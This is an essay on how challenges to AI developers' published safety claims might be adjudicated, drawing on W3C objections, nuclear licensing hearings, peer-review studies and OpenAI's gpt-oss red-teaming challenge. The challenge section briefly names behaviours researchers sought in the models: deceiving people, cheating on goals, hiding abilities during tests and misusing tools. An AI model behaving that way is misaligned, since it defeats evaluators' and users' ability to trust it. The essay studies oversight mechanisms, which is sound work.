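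Mediation works best for misunderstandings, such as when the company tested the wrong version. It is less suitable for a dispute over a published safety claim, because the two sides can settle in private. The student might accept her $500 and drop her objection even though the system card is still wrong.

### Web standards: a council of peers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes many of the technical standards that browsers follow. Its members are mostly companies, universities and other organisations, and it tries to work by consensus. Someone who can't accept a decision can register a *Formal Objection*, which W3C has to resolve. W3C staff first try to find an agreement. If they can't, according to W3C, they write a report and the W3C Council decides. The Council includes people from the staff and two other bodies, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. W3C's member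 organisations elect most of the members of those two bodies.

#### The phone that only pretended to vibrate

One W3C case began with a false claim about the Vibration API, a standard that lets a web page make a phone vibrate. The standard's supporting report listed Firefox among the browsers that had implemented it, but Firefox contained only stubs, code that accepted the command and did nothing. Caceres (2024), an Apple employee, asked W3C in May 2024 to consider declaring the standard obsolete.

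W3C asked its members to review the proposal by November 5, 2024. One member, whom W3C did not name, maintained a Formal Objection. The objector argued that developers were using the standard, and that W3C could deal with complaints about privacy or the number of browsers by improving it.

W3C's *Team report on Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* (2025) advised the Council to overrule the objection. The staff thought that browsers which had dropped the feature were unlikely to bring it back without further work on the standard, including on permissions. The report also includes a reply in which the objector complained that the staff had treated browser makers' future plans as known, and had not explained why this standard was a special case or why W3C couldn't wait for the replacement already under way.

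The Council upheld the objection in August 2025, nine months after the review closed and 15 months after Cáceres's request. Le Hégaret announced in *Vibration API (Second Edition) Specification as Obsolete Recommendation* that the standard would keep its status. The Council recommended that the working group document its plan for the standard and a compelling rationale for it. The group was also supposed to document which browsers currently implemented the feature, and people were still discussing how to do that in April 2026. Cáceres argued then that regenerating the old kind of report would repeat the original problem, because a test score from a given date can't show that a browser later removed the feature.

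Caceres was right about Firefox but did not get the remedy he wanted. A panel on AI safety claims would also have to decide separately whether an objection is correct and what remedy to order. It might find that a sentence in a system card is false but that withdrawing the model would be excessive. In that case it should order the correction straight away, because a developer that wins the argument about the remedy may otherwise be slow to fix the sentence.

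#### How often objectors win

W3C lists ten cases under its formal process. The Council upheld the objection in one, the Vibration case, and overruled objections in five. In three others, the potential Council members skipped the full procedure by agreeing unanimously to adopt the staff's recommendation, and in the remaining case they handed the decision to W3C's chief executive. W3C also lists five earlier cases from a trial of the system.

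Objectors win only one in ten of the cases that reach the Council, but most of the easy cases never get that far because the staff have already tried to settle them. The Council can also broker a deal. W3C's *Council Report on the Formal Objections Against the Timed Text Working Charter* (2023) describes one of the trial cases, in which Apple and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had both objected. The Council suggested a change, the working group accepted it, and Apple withdrew its objection, an outcome that a count of wins would leave out. Mozilla thought the change was not enough, so the Council still had to rule.

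The published reasons are probably the best feature of the system. In June 2026 the Council overruled an objection to a standard for digital identity documents. The objector complained that the standard relied on an outside document, although W3C's own guidance advised caution about references that aren't free for everyone to read. W3C's report (2026) cites the staff's judgement that keeping the reference was the best option. Readers can see how much the Council relied on the staff and compare this with the Vibration case, where it rejected their advice.

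#### Judges with an interest

People who know enough to judge a web standard usually work for a company that it affects. W3C considered and rejected strict rules for excluding them. W3C (2023) explains that it was hard to say who counts as a party. If a company objects, the parties might include the employee who filed the objection, her colleagues, or anyone who agrees with her. The most active people arguably have an interest in everything. Excluding them all would leave a small panel with less expertise and less legitimacy. It would also encourage people to protect their seats by lobbying in private instead of speaking openly.

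This argument is more persuasive for web standards than for AI. A bad ruling about phone vibration is a nuisance, and W3C wasn't deciding whether anyone was guilty. If a panel had to decide whether a company misled the public about a biological-weapons test, few people would accept one of its employees as a judge. A workable rule might exclude employees of the developer, the challenger and their direct competitors, and require all other panel members to disclose their connections.

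### Nuclear reactors: a reply for everyone or a judge for a few

Nuclear regulators come closest to judging a complete safety case. Britain and the United States both let outsiders contest one, in very different ways.

In Britain, a company with a new reactor design can ask the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the environmental regulators to assess it before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The company publishes its safety case on a website, leaving out sensitive security and commercial material, and invites comments. Anyone can comment without showing that the reactor affects them. The company must answer, and the regulators can read both the comment and the reply while they assess the full safety case, including the unpublished material.

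The regulators decide and publish their reasons. The process is slow. It took about five years for the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design accepted in February 2022. Even after a design is accepted, the operator needs a site licence before it can build. Commenters get an answer but no hearing, and if they find the answer evasive, they can only hope that the regulators notice.

In the United States, someone who objects to a reactor licence can get a hearing before judges, but has to qualify for it. She first needs standing, meaning that the licence could affect her interests. For a new power reactor, living within about 50 miles is normally enough. She then has to submit at least one *contention*, a specific objection to the application. Under 10 CFR 2.309, the regulation on hearing requests, a contention must:

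- state the specific issue of law or fact she wants to raise
- briefly explain the basis for it
- fall within the scope of the proceeding
- be material to a finding that the regulator has to make
- include the facts or expert opinions that support it, with references
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by identifying the parts of the application she disputes and why, or what the application wrongly leaves out.

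The objection thezvi raised to Claim 6 of Anthropic's August report would do fairly well on this test. It identifies a particular claim, disputes the reasoning behind it and bears directly on the estimate of risk, though it might fail on expert support. The objection that "AI companies can't be trusted to test their own models" would fail nearly every part of the test.

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board decides which contentions to admit and later rules on those still in dispute. Each board has three members, drawn from a panel of legal and technical judges at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The judges are independent of the staff who review the application, although the NRC employs both. The losing side can ask the commissioners who run the NRC to review the decision, though the NRC describes this review as discretionary. After that, the losing side can go to court.

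#### How many objections get through

The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposal to change the hearing rules, reports that over the past 20 years the agency granted at least one request in 60% of the licensing proceedings where people requested hearings. Most individual contentions failed. For the next five years, the NRC expects requests in about 15 proceedings a year. It expects nine of these to get past admission and five to reach a full hearing on the evidence. In the other four, the dispute would be resolved earlier, for example by the applicant supplying a missing analysis, which may be all the objector wanted.

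The boards can be selective about which contentions they admit. In May 2008, an environmental group submitted eight contentions against the owner's application to build a third reactor at the North Anna plant in Virginia. The board admitted part of one that August and found the other seven inadmissible (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, 2009). At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, Eric Epstein challenged a 20-year licence renewal on financial, water-use and emergency-planning grounds. The board found that he had standing but had submitted no admissible contentions (Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, 2007).

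A contention can also fail after it is admitted. Opponents of a licence renewal at Oyster Creek in New Jersey argued that the owner's plans for detecting corrosion in a safety structure were inadequate. The board admitted one of their contentions, heard evidence on it and decided that the contention lacked merit. The NRC renewed the licence.

#### Does strict admission shut people out?

An obvious complaint about the rules is that they require too much, too early. An applicant may spend years preparing thousands of pages. Members of the public have had 60 days to read them, find an expert and write an objection that can survive opposition from the company's lawyers and often the NRC's. When the operator of the Turkey Point plant in Florida applied to renew its licences, it faced three requests containing 17 contentions, ten of them from one man without a lawyer, according to the Atomic Safety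 and Licensing Board (2019). The operator opposed all three requests.

The NRC estimates that a challenger spends 1,950 hours on an average proceeding, about a year of full-time work for one person. The applicant spends 3,925 hours, the agency's staff 4,150, and the judges and the lawyers who help with appeals 4,700. The figure for challengers is a rough guess, because the agency had no data on them and halved the applicant's hours. If it is roughly right, few people can take part without an organisation behind them.

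The NRC deliberately made it harder to get objections admitted. A history by the agency's lawyers traces the rules to the years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to NRC, the agency made standing easier to get but required objectors to show a genuine dispute and support it with facts or expert opinions, "in order to prevent intervention abuses". The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the stricter rule and lost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1990), the D.C. Circuit noted that the law "nowhere describes the content of a hearing", which left the agency broad discretion. Courts still defer to the agency. In a case about a storage site for spent nuclear fuel, Rao (2024) held that the NRC had reasonably refused to admit the objectors' factual contentions.

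Defenders of strict admission say it keeps hearings to questions a judge can decide. The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), complains of "protracted litigation over issues with limited material impact" on safety or the environment even under the present rules. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, in *NIA Public Comments*, supports keeping the public's opportunity to raise concerns but asks boards to be strict about late objections.

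Both sides have a point, but some of the six requirements are easier to defend than others. Identifying the disputed passage and explaining why it matters takes a critic little effort and saves everyone else a lot of time. Supplying expert evidence before she has seen the company's records is much harder. AI developers keep most of the evidence, so requiring this would exclude nearly everybody outside the company. A better rule would guarantee a written answer to any specific, material objection, and require expert support only if the critic then wants a hearing.

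#### A faster clock

Congress in 2024 and the president in 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to speed up. The agency finished new hearing rules on October 30, 2026, and they took effect on December 3. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), earlier hearings often took years. The new rules sort cases by complexity into three tracks. Gayed's summary for investors, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026), lists the targets for finishing, counted from the hearing notice, as 262 days for the most complex cases, 217 for most renewals and amendments, and 147 to 162 for the simplest.

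Much of the time saved comes from starting hearings earlier. They used to begin after the agency's staff had finished their technical review, but will now generally begin once a board admits a contention. The objector may therefore have to argue her case before the staff publish findings that could have helped her. She also gets less time to ask for a hearing, 45 days in the middle track and 30 in the fastest.

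The NRC received only 33 separate comments on its proposal, yet it dropped two of the planned changes. One would have required the parties to argue more of the merits in their first filings, and the other would have had boards consider standing and the admissibility of contentions in separate rounds. Non-lawyers can still represent themselves, and the standard for admitting a contention stayed the same.

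### When the developer writes the rules of the contest

There are few examples of anyone deciding a dispute about an AI safety claim. OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge of August 2025 is a useful one because so many people could take part. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone could download. It offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new vulnerabilities in them and said a panel of experts from OpenAI and other leading labs would judge the entries.

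Challengers here had the unusual advantage of being able to run the model on their own computers, as often as they liked, with no account for OpenAI to ban. The judges could run the same model to check their results, and nobody could claim that the company had quietly changed it.

But OpenAI decided which findings counted. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that OpenAI asked for vulnerabilities nobody had reported before, without making clear which ones it already knew about or whether it had dealt with them. It was interested in models that deceive people, cheat on their goals, hide their abilities during tests or misuse their tools. It did not prioritize more familiar problems, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots.

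Those rules make sense for a research contest, since OpenAI wanted new findings and would learn very little by paying 1,000 people for the same jailbreak. But they are poor rules for deciding whether a model is safe, because an unfixed flaw contradicts a safety claim whether or not it was already known.

The scope also left out one of OpenAI's most important claims. Alongside the models, the company published a paper on the worst a determined attacker could do with them, focusing on biology and hacking. Someone who thought the paper underestimated the biological risk would not have found that subject among the priorities Weedon lists. There were good reasons not to invite thousands of strangers to try to make a model more useful for biological weapons, but it meant that an outsider could win a prize without testing the paper's claim.

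Weedon asks how the company weighs different views, which risks it chooses to reduce, and whether the findings lead to real changes or only to more documentation. OpenAI had written that every new issue could become a reusable test. That would help with later models, but people had already downloaded these two, and OpenAI couldn't recall them. The DEF CON event was less ambitious and had a much smaller prize fund, but its judges asked whether a finding should change the model card. A contest meant to test a safety claim should also start from the claim.

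### Choosing an adjudicator

The four established systems give quite different answers to the same questions.

| | CVE disputes | W3C objections | UK design assessment | US reactor hearings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The numbering authority, then its Root, then a Top-Level Root | The W3C Council | The nuclear and environmental regulators | A board of three judges |
| Who appoints them | The CVE programme | Mostly the member organisations, by election | The government | The NRC |
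| What they see | Mainly what the two sides send | The staff's report and the objector's arguments | The full safety case | Filings, testimony and some confidential evidence |
| Published reasons | A short note on the entry | A report | Detailed assessments | A written decision |
| Time | Varies with the dispute | Nine months in the Vibration case | About five years for the UK HPR1000 | 147 to 262 days under the new targets |
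| Appeal | To the next level | To a vote of the members | Only to the courts | To the commissioners, then the courts |
| What a ruling can change | The catalogue entry | The disputed decision | Whether the design is acceptable | Whether the licence is issued, and on what terms |
| In the meantime | The entry stays up, marked as disputed | The disputed change waits | Nobody builds the reactor | Some licences have to wait |

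AI differs most in the last row. An American company can't operate a new reactor while it waits for a licence, so it has a strong reason to want a quick decision. An AI developer normally releases the model before any decision is made. Anthropic's last two system cards came out ten weeks apart, which is less than half the time the NRC allows for its simplest cases.

A developer could have disputes decided by its own panel, by peers, by an independent body or by a public authority.

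The AI company's own panel is the cheapest and fastest option. Its members know the system, can read everything and don't need a confidentiality agreement. They will usually be right about whether a jailbreak works, since a false denial is easy to expose. They are much less reliable when the question calls for judgement and millions of dollars in sales depend on the answer. It makes sense for the panel to make the first decision, by a deadline, with someone else available to hear an appeal.

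Peers have the expertise, and they may be stricter than people expect, because engineers care what other engineers think of them. But an AI developer's closest peers are its competitors. It can't show them its training methods, and they might go easy on a weak argument that they also use, or be hard on a rival. Academics and people from nonprofits avoid some of these problems, but they often have friends or former colleagues at the companies, as critics of METR point out.

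An independent body, such as the panel proposed in Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, could hire its own experts and see confidential evidence without competing with anyone. Its power would most likely come from a contract in which developers agree in advance to supply documents and publish its rulings. A developer could refuse to sign, or leave after losing an embarrassing case, though customers and insurers might discourage this by insisting on membership. The body would also need funding that doesn't depend on pleasing any one company, such as a fee that every member pays whether or not anyone challenges its claims.

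A public authority doesn't need the developer's consent to act. If the law allows, it can demand records, fine a company or keep a model off the market. A private panel can't do any of those things to a company that refuses to cooperate. But a public authority answers to politicians, who can change its priorities. The 2025 order that directed the NRC to streamline its hearings also directed it to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. An authority may also have its own interests, as the NSA does in being able to break encryption. And it may struggle to hire people who could earn several times as much at the companies they would be judging.

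#### Who picks the panel

Appointment matters as much as the type of body. Suppose each of three panel members would independently reach the right answer 80% of the time. A majority of them would be right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of cases. Now suppose that each side picks one member, that these two always vote for whoever picked them, and that the third is neutral. Their votes cancel out, so the third member decides every case alone and the panel is right only 80% of the time. If the developer picks two such members, it never loses.

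The gain from a neutral panel is limited because three people who read the same misleading document tend to make the same mistake. It is still worth keeping both parties out of the selection. An independent body could maintain a list of perhaps 50 qualified people and draw three at random for each dispute, replacing anyone with a serious conflict of interest. A developer would then have to influence most of the list to be confident of getting a friendly panel.

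#### Different disputes, different judges

The best adjudicator depends on the dispute. If the student's jailbreak works, the developer should be able to confirm it within a week. If the developer denies that it works, or says that the result doesn't contradict its system card, the student should be able to appeal to an independent panel that can run the test itself.

A dispute about a risk report should go to a panel of that kind as soon as the developer answers in writing, because no quick test would embarrass a developer that gave a bad answer. The panel would need to see the unpublished version of the report. It could rule on the argument without claiming to know the exact risk, much as METR did when it found Anthropic's staff survey inadequate.

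A public authority should decide whether to fine a company or take a model off the market, since these decisions affect people who never agreed to accept a private panel's rulings. The authority could still use the panel's findings as evidence.

The panel should always publish its reasons and say which sentences of the developer's claim it upholds. If the developer loses, it should have to correct the claim within a few days, even while it appeals an order to change the model. If the developer wins, the challenge should stay on the record next to the ruling, so that anyone with the same objection can see why it failed or notice that the model has since changed.

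## What science shows about finding and correcting errors

A panel that judges safety claims will rely on experts to find flaws in an argument, as scientific journals do. Researchers have measured how well this works by planting errors in papers, giving the same papers to two committees, and tracking what journals do when someone reports a mistake.

### Planted errors

In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues sent reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, a paper containing eight deliberate weaknesses. On average, the reviewers who replied commented on about two of them.

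Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2008. The *BMJ* invited 607 reviewers and gave them three reports of randomised trials with the authors' names removed and nine major errors added, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and they found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers don't seem to do better with real papers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of trials.

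A journal normally uses several reviewers, which helps if they notice different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others. Three reviewers would together find

1 − 0.71³ ≈ 0.64

or 64% of the errors, and ten would find about 97%. Now suppose that half the errors are so subtle that no reviewer ever finds them, and that each reviewer finds 58% of the rest. The average reviewer does just as well as before, but three reviewers find only 46% of the errors, and no number of them can find more than half. If a safety case needs more reviewers, it is therefore better to add people with different skills than more people of the same kind.

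*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and finds that training, mentoring and feedback had no clear effect on the quality of their reports. In the one trial that measured time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript whether or not they had been trained.

The detection rates of the *BMJ*'s reviewers probably don't apply to safety cases. Those reviewers had only the text, while METR spent nine weeks on one section of a risk report and could ask the company questions. But the experiments show that approval from two or three experts is weak evidence that a document contains no serious errors.

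This method would work well for AI safety cases. Someone could plant ten errors in a copy of a safety case, give it to the reviewers and count how many they find, as long as nobody used that copy to make a real decision. The test would cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, so a good score wouldn't show that reviewers can spot a failure nobody has imagined.

### Two committees, the same papers

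The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested whether reviewers agree with each other. In 2014 the conference's chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 170 of its 1,678 submissions to two committees that worked separately, a test they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, with 882 papers, in which the committees didn't know that another committee was reviewing the same paper.

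They disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the papers. That sounds tolerable, but most submissions fail, so two committees will often agree by chance. If each had accepted 22.7% of papers at random, which was the actual rate, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.35

or 35% of them. The committees did better than that, but not by a great deal. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The figure in 2014 was 49.5%.

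The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 for special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

Much of this disagreement is about taste, because reviewers have to judge whether a paper is interesting and important as well as whether it is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that many papers could have been either accepted or rejected. When they excluded cases that a committee had marked as borderline, disagreement fell to 16%. Reviewers of a safety claim might agree more often, because they only have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

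Some disagreements were more serious. The conference rejected four papers for flaws it considered fatal, although one committee had accepted them. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, a decision much like judging whether a safety claim needs a closer look. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only three in common.

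These experiments can't show which committee was right, because nobody had an answer key. Two committees could also agree and both be wrong.

When two teams review the same safety case separately, the overlap in their findings gives a rough idea of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds ten flaws and the other finds eight, including four of the first team's ten. The second team found 40% of the flaws the first team found. If it also found 40% of all the flaws, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, so about six remain. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams notice the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones, and it is meaningless if they talk to each other before finishing.

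### What journals do when someone reports a mistake

PubPeer is a website where anyone can comment on a published scientific paper, anonymously if they like. It opened in 2012, and people use it mostly to report errors and suspected fraud. Moderators expect comments to contain only facts, logic and information that anyone can verify. PubPeer also asks commenters to avoid words such as "glaring" and "catastrophic".

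Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, sorted 17,244 papers by the comments they had received. Commenters had alleged an error or misconduct in 14,290 of them. Journals had published a correction, warning or retraction for 21.5% of these. Corrections typically came 296 days after the comment, and retractions 541 days after.

Some of the allegations were surely wrong, so journals didn't necessarily fail in the other 78.5% of cases. But journals act far more often after somebody with authority has ruled on a case. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós cite three earlier studies in which journals had acted on 73 to 90% of papers that had been through a misconduct investigation, though these were probably also the clearest cases. Comments that only criticised a paper's methods or interpretation led to a notice about 4% of the time. Many of these were ordinary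 scientific disagreements that called for no correction, but an objection to the reasoning in a risk report would look much the same to an editor.

Journals may not know about the comments. In a small study presented at the Peer Review Congress, the editors of three journals were unaware of what people had posted about their papers, and authors had replied to comments on only 4% of the papers. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop (deevybee, 2026) estimates in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* that one employee of a publisher could check all the new posts in about 40 minutes a day.

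Bishop also took 800 highly cited papers that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025, and checked whether each had an earlier comment on PubPeer. She had expected 10 to 20% of them to have one, but found that 58% did. Ten prolific commenters had made the first comment on 27% of the papers. These figures suggest that outsiders find a large share of the serious problems, and that a few persistent people find many of them, though they don't prove that the comments caused the retractions.

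#### Writing to the editor

Reporting a problem directly to the journal isn't much quicker. Between 2017 and 2024, Ben Mol and colleagues wrote to journals about 891 medical papers, mostly on women's health, whose data looked untrustworthy. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) reports that the journals had decided only 30% of the cases. It estimates a median time to a decision of 38 months, about as long as Anthropic has had a safety framework. A British parliamentary committee had recommended two months.

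When journals did decide, they retracted the paper or published a warning 86% of the time, so most of the complaints in those cases were sound. Speed varied a lot by publisher, with Karger taking a median of seven months and Termedia having decided none of its 11 cases. The guidelines that the journals follow set no deadlines, and they recommend that the authors' own institution investigate, although it has an interest in the result.

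Meanwhile, doctors keep using the papers. In one example from Shivantha and colleagues, the guidelines on a device used during caesarean sections changed only after a journal retracted the main trial, five years after somebody first raised concerns.

#### A journal that breaks its own rules

The COMPare project is probably the best parallel for a claim such as "we followed our framework". Five leading medical journals had endorsed CONSORT, a standard that requires a paper on a clinical trial to report everything the researchers planned to measure and to declare any changes. Otherwise, researchers can measure 20 things and write about only the two that came out well.

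*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial the five journals published over six weeks in 2015. Of 67 trials, 58 broke the standard. The team sent a letter about each of the 58, limited to points anyone could check, and put all its data online. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), after a median delay of 99 days. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 they received.

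The evidence was good. The team reported 756 discrepancies and later learned of mistakes in two of them. But some editors didn't accept the standard their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. The deadlines were also one-sided, since *The Lancet* gave critics two weeks to submit letters but took an average of 150 days to publish them.

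A challenger who accuses an AI developer of breaking its framework could easily get a similar reply. It would help if she could publish her evidence somewhere the developer doesn't control, as Goldacre and colleagues did, and if someone other than the developer decided what the framework required.

#### Corrections that don't correct

A reply or a correction doesn't always resolve the problem. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, found problems, mainly duplicated images, in 243 of 608 papers on a type of stroke. They reported the problems to the journals and on PubPeer. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 papers and retracted 19. But in nine of the 55 corrected papers, some problems remained or the team found new ones. One journal replaced an image without telling readers and added a notice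 only after the team complained.

Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2023), in *Responses to concerns raised about publications don’t address the concerns raised*, describe journals that replied to their report on a group of trials without addressing any of the concerns in it. A count of replies would make those journals look responsive. If AI developers have to answer challenges, the public record should list each objection next to any answer the developer gave, so readers can see which objections went unanswered.

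### Paying people to look

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern run by the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues, works like a bug bounty for published research, mostly in psychology. It plans 100 reviews and has 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) to spend over four years, according to Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science*.

A reviewer gets up to 1,000 francs to check a highly cited paper's code, statistics and references, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding errors, which rises with their severity. Authors get 250 francs for preparing their files and answering questions. The base fee improves on an ordinary bounty because it also pays for a careful search that finds nothing. Most AI bounties pay only for successful searches, so the public seldom learns how hard anyone looked before a safeguard failed or held.

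Paying by severity gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, so someone else has to check their work. According to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, a supervisor evaluates the reviewer's report and sends it to the authors, who can defend themselves. The programme then publishes a summary and recommends anything from a minor correction to a retraction. A commenter on *The ERROR project*, a blog post about the programme, wondered whether an author could make a mistake on purpose, tip off a friend and split the bonus. This seems unlikely in science, where the author's reputation is worth more than 2,500 francs, but AI bounties can be much larger, and an employee could leak a flaw to a friend without anyone knowing whose mistake it was.

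ERROR can check a paper only if its authors agree, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* explains. Their cooperation gives reviewers the data and code they need, but authors who suspect a problem can refuse, so the papers ERROR checks are probably better than average. An AI developer with the same choice might let reviewers test only its strongest claims.

The programme posted its first review in May 2024, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. The reviewer found errors, but the journal's editor decided that they didn't warrant a correction. The editor may well have been right, since most papers contain some harmless mistakes. But the programme pays only for a search and a recommendation, and the journal decides whether to act on the recommendation.

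### Machine learning has fewer ways to correct itself

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have even less power than journals to correct a paper. After a conference accepts a paper, usually nobody can force the authors to withdraw it or attach a correction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could publish reviewed criticism of earlier papers.

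Researchers have contested prominent papers, including one that won an award at a major conference in 2022 for a method that was supposed to protect the privacy of training data. Critics found that it protected privacy no better than a naive alternative, and that one of the proofs relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion. Another method, InstaHide, was also supposed to keep data private, but its inventors never defined "private." Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, complained that this made it impossible to write a paper showing that the method failed. Vague safety claims create the same problem for anyone trying to challenge them.

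Critics have little reason to publish what they find. One researcher discovered that a new training method had looked good only because its inventors had set up the older method badly. He described this only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it. Critiques published in less prominent places may reach few people. One in the online journal *Distill* has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

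Under the proposal, the conference would link each critique to the original paper and let the original authors respond. Reviewers would ask whether the critique is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, whether it helps future research, and how influential the criticised work is. They would reject minor complaints, such as disputes over who deserves credit for an idea.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider several objections to a special conference track for critiques. Good critiques can already get into the main conference, but reviewers there are often indifferent to the paper under attack, and occasionally have ties to it. A special track might also attract petty or hostile submissions, so Schaeffer and colleagues want strict criteria. The most serious risk is that a refutation can itself be wrong. In one case, critics reported that a defence against attacks on image classifiers didn't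 work, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The original authors are the most likely to catch such errors, so it makes sense to involve them, but they shouldn't vote on whether the critique appears.

#### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS published the proposal in 2025 as a position paper. The closest thing to it so far is a reproducibility track at the 2026 conference, for studies that test whether published results hold up. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a careful study that fails to reproduce a result is just as valuable as one that confirms it. The organisers accepted 16 papers, whose authors are due to present them in Sydney this month. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment.

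The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge is narrower than the conference track for refutations and critiques that Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. Authors must first get their paper accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The challenge also focuses on whether results can be reproduced, and a result can be reproducible even when the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text written by earlier models. Others could repeat the experiments, but each new model in them had trained only on the output of the one before. When researchers mixed in real data, most of the decline disappeared. Similarly, someone could repeat Anthropic's survey of 16 employees and get the same answers without coming any closer to showing that the risk was very low.

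An independent analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented references. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog, describes a debate about whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors fix them.

### A proposal for frontier safety claims

Four Oxford researchers argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to check. They want NeurIPS to demand more evidence before it publishes such claims.

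They define a *frontier AI safety claim* as a published assertion that is liable to influence governance, standards or purchasing. It must concern the safety or controllability of a highly capable general-purpose model, or how well someone has reduced the model's risks to society. A model counts if its training used more computation than a legal threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations. A paper also counts if it reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or copying itself. This prevents anyone from avoiding the definition by training a small but dangerous model.

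Under this definition, a score such as "the model refused 94% of harmful requests" is only a description on its own. It becomes a safety claim if someone uses it to argue that the model is fit for release, stays below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards.

#### Three levels of disclosure

Authors would list every safety claim in their paper, describe exactly which version of the system they tested and under what conditions, and assign each claim to one of three tiers. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model called Frontier-7B:

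- *Public.* Its refusal rate on a public set of dangerous requests went from 71% to 94% after training. The authors release everything needed to rerun the test, and the claim gets full weight. (The sample text calls this change a reduction, which is the sort of slip that peer review is supposed to catch.)
- *Controlled.* On 2,400 confidential prompts about weapons, the model stayed below a danger threshold. Publishing the prompts would be risky, so a confidential panel examines them, and the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy.
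- *Restricted.* Ninety days of monitoring turned up no escalation of incidents. Outsiders can't see the evidence even in confidence, so the authors may mention this as background but can't use it to justify releasing the model.

The rule for restricted claims is the best part of the proposal, and it would work just as well for a system card. A company could keep its evidence secret but would then have to claim less.

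The panel would have five to seven members, all either academics with no ties to the companies or staff of national AI safety institutes. They would serve fixed three-year terms and stand aside if they had worked with the authors in the past five years. The system would log who viewed which material. One expert, rather than the full panel, could review confidential material that isn't dangerous. The panel would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate, while ordinary reviewers judged the rest of the paper.

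NeurIPS would introduce only a checklist in the first year, try out the panel on at most five papers in the second, and begin using public labels and sanctions in the third. Authors who justified a tier poorly would have to revise their paper. If they refused to move a claim to the tier the reviewers thought right, the conference would treat the claim as weaker in its summary of the reviews. If they had asked for confidential review in bad faith, the conference would reject the paper without further review.

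#### Would it work?

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that dangerous details must stay secret, and they reply that confidential review is already normal in medical ethics and software security. They accept that companies could influence the panel or that material could leak, and rely on the membership rules and access logs to limit both risks. Some critics say a laboratory test can't be reproduced in real use. The description of the test would at least show how it differs from real use.

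The other two objections are harder to answer. AI companies can publish their safety claims without a conference, and stricter rules might drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim when the company can't meet even the controlled standard. This is true of research papers, but the claims that matter most for a release usually appear in system cards and risk reports. Companies publish those themselves, and the sanctions affect only the paper.

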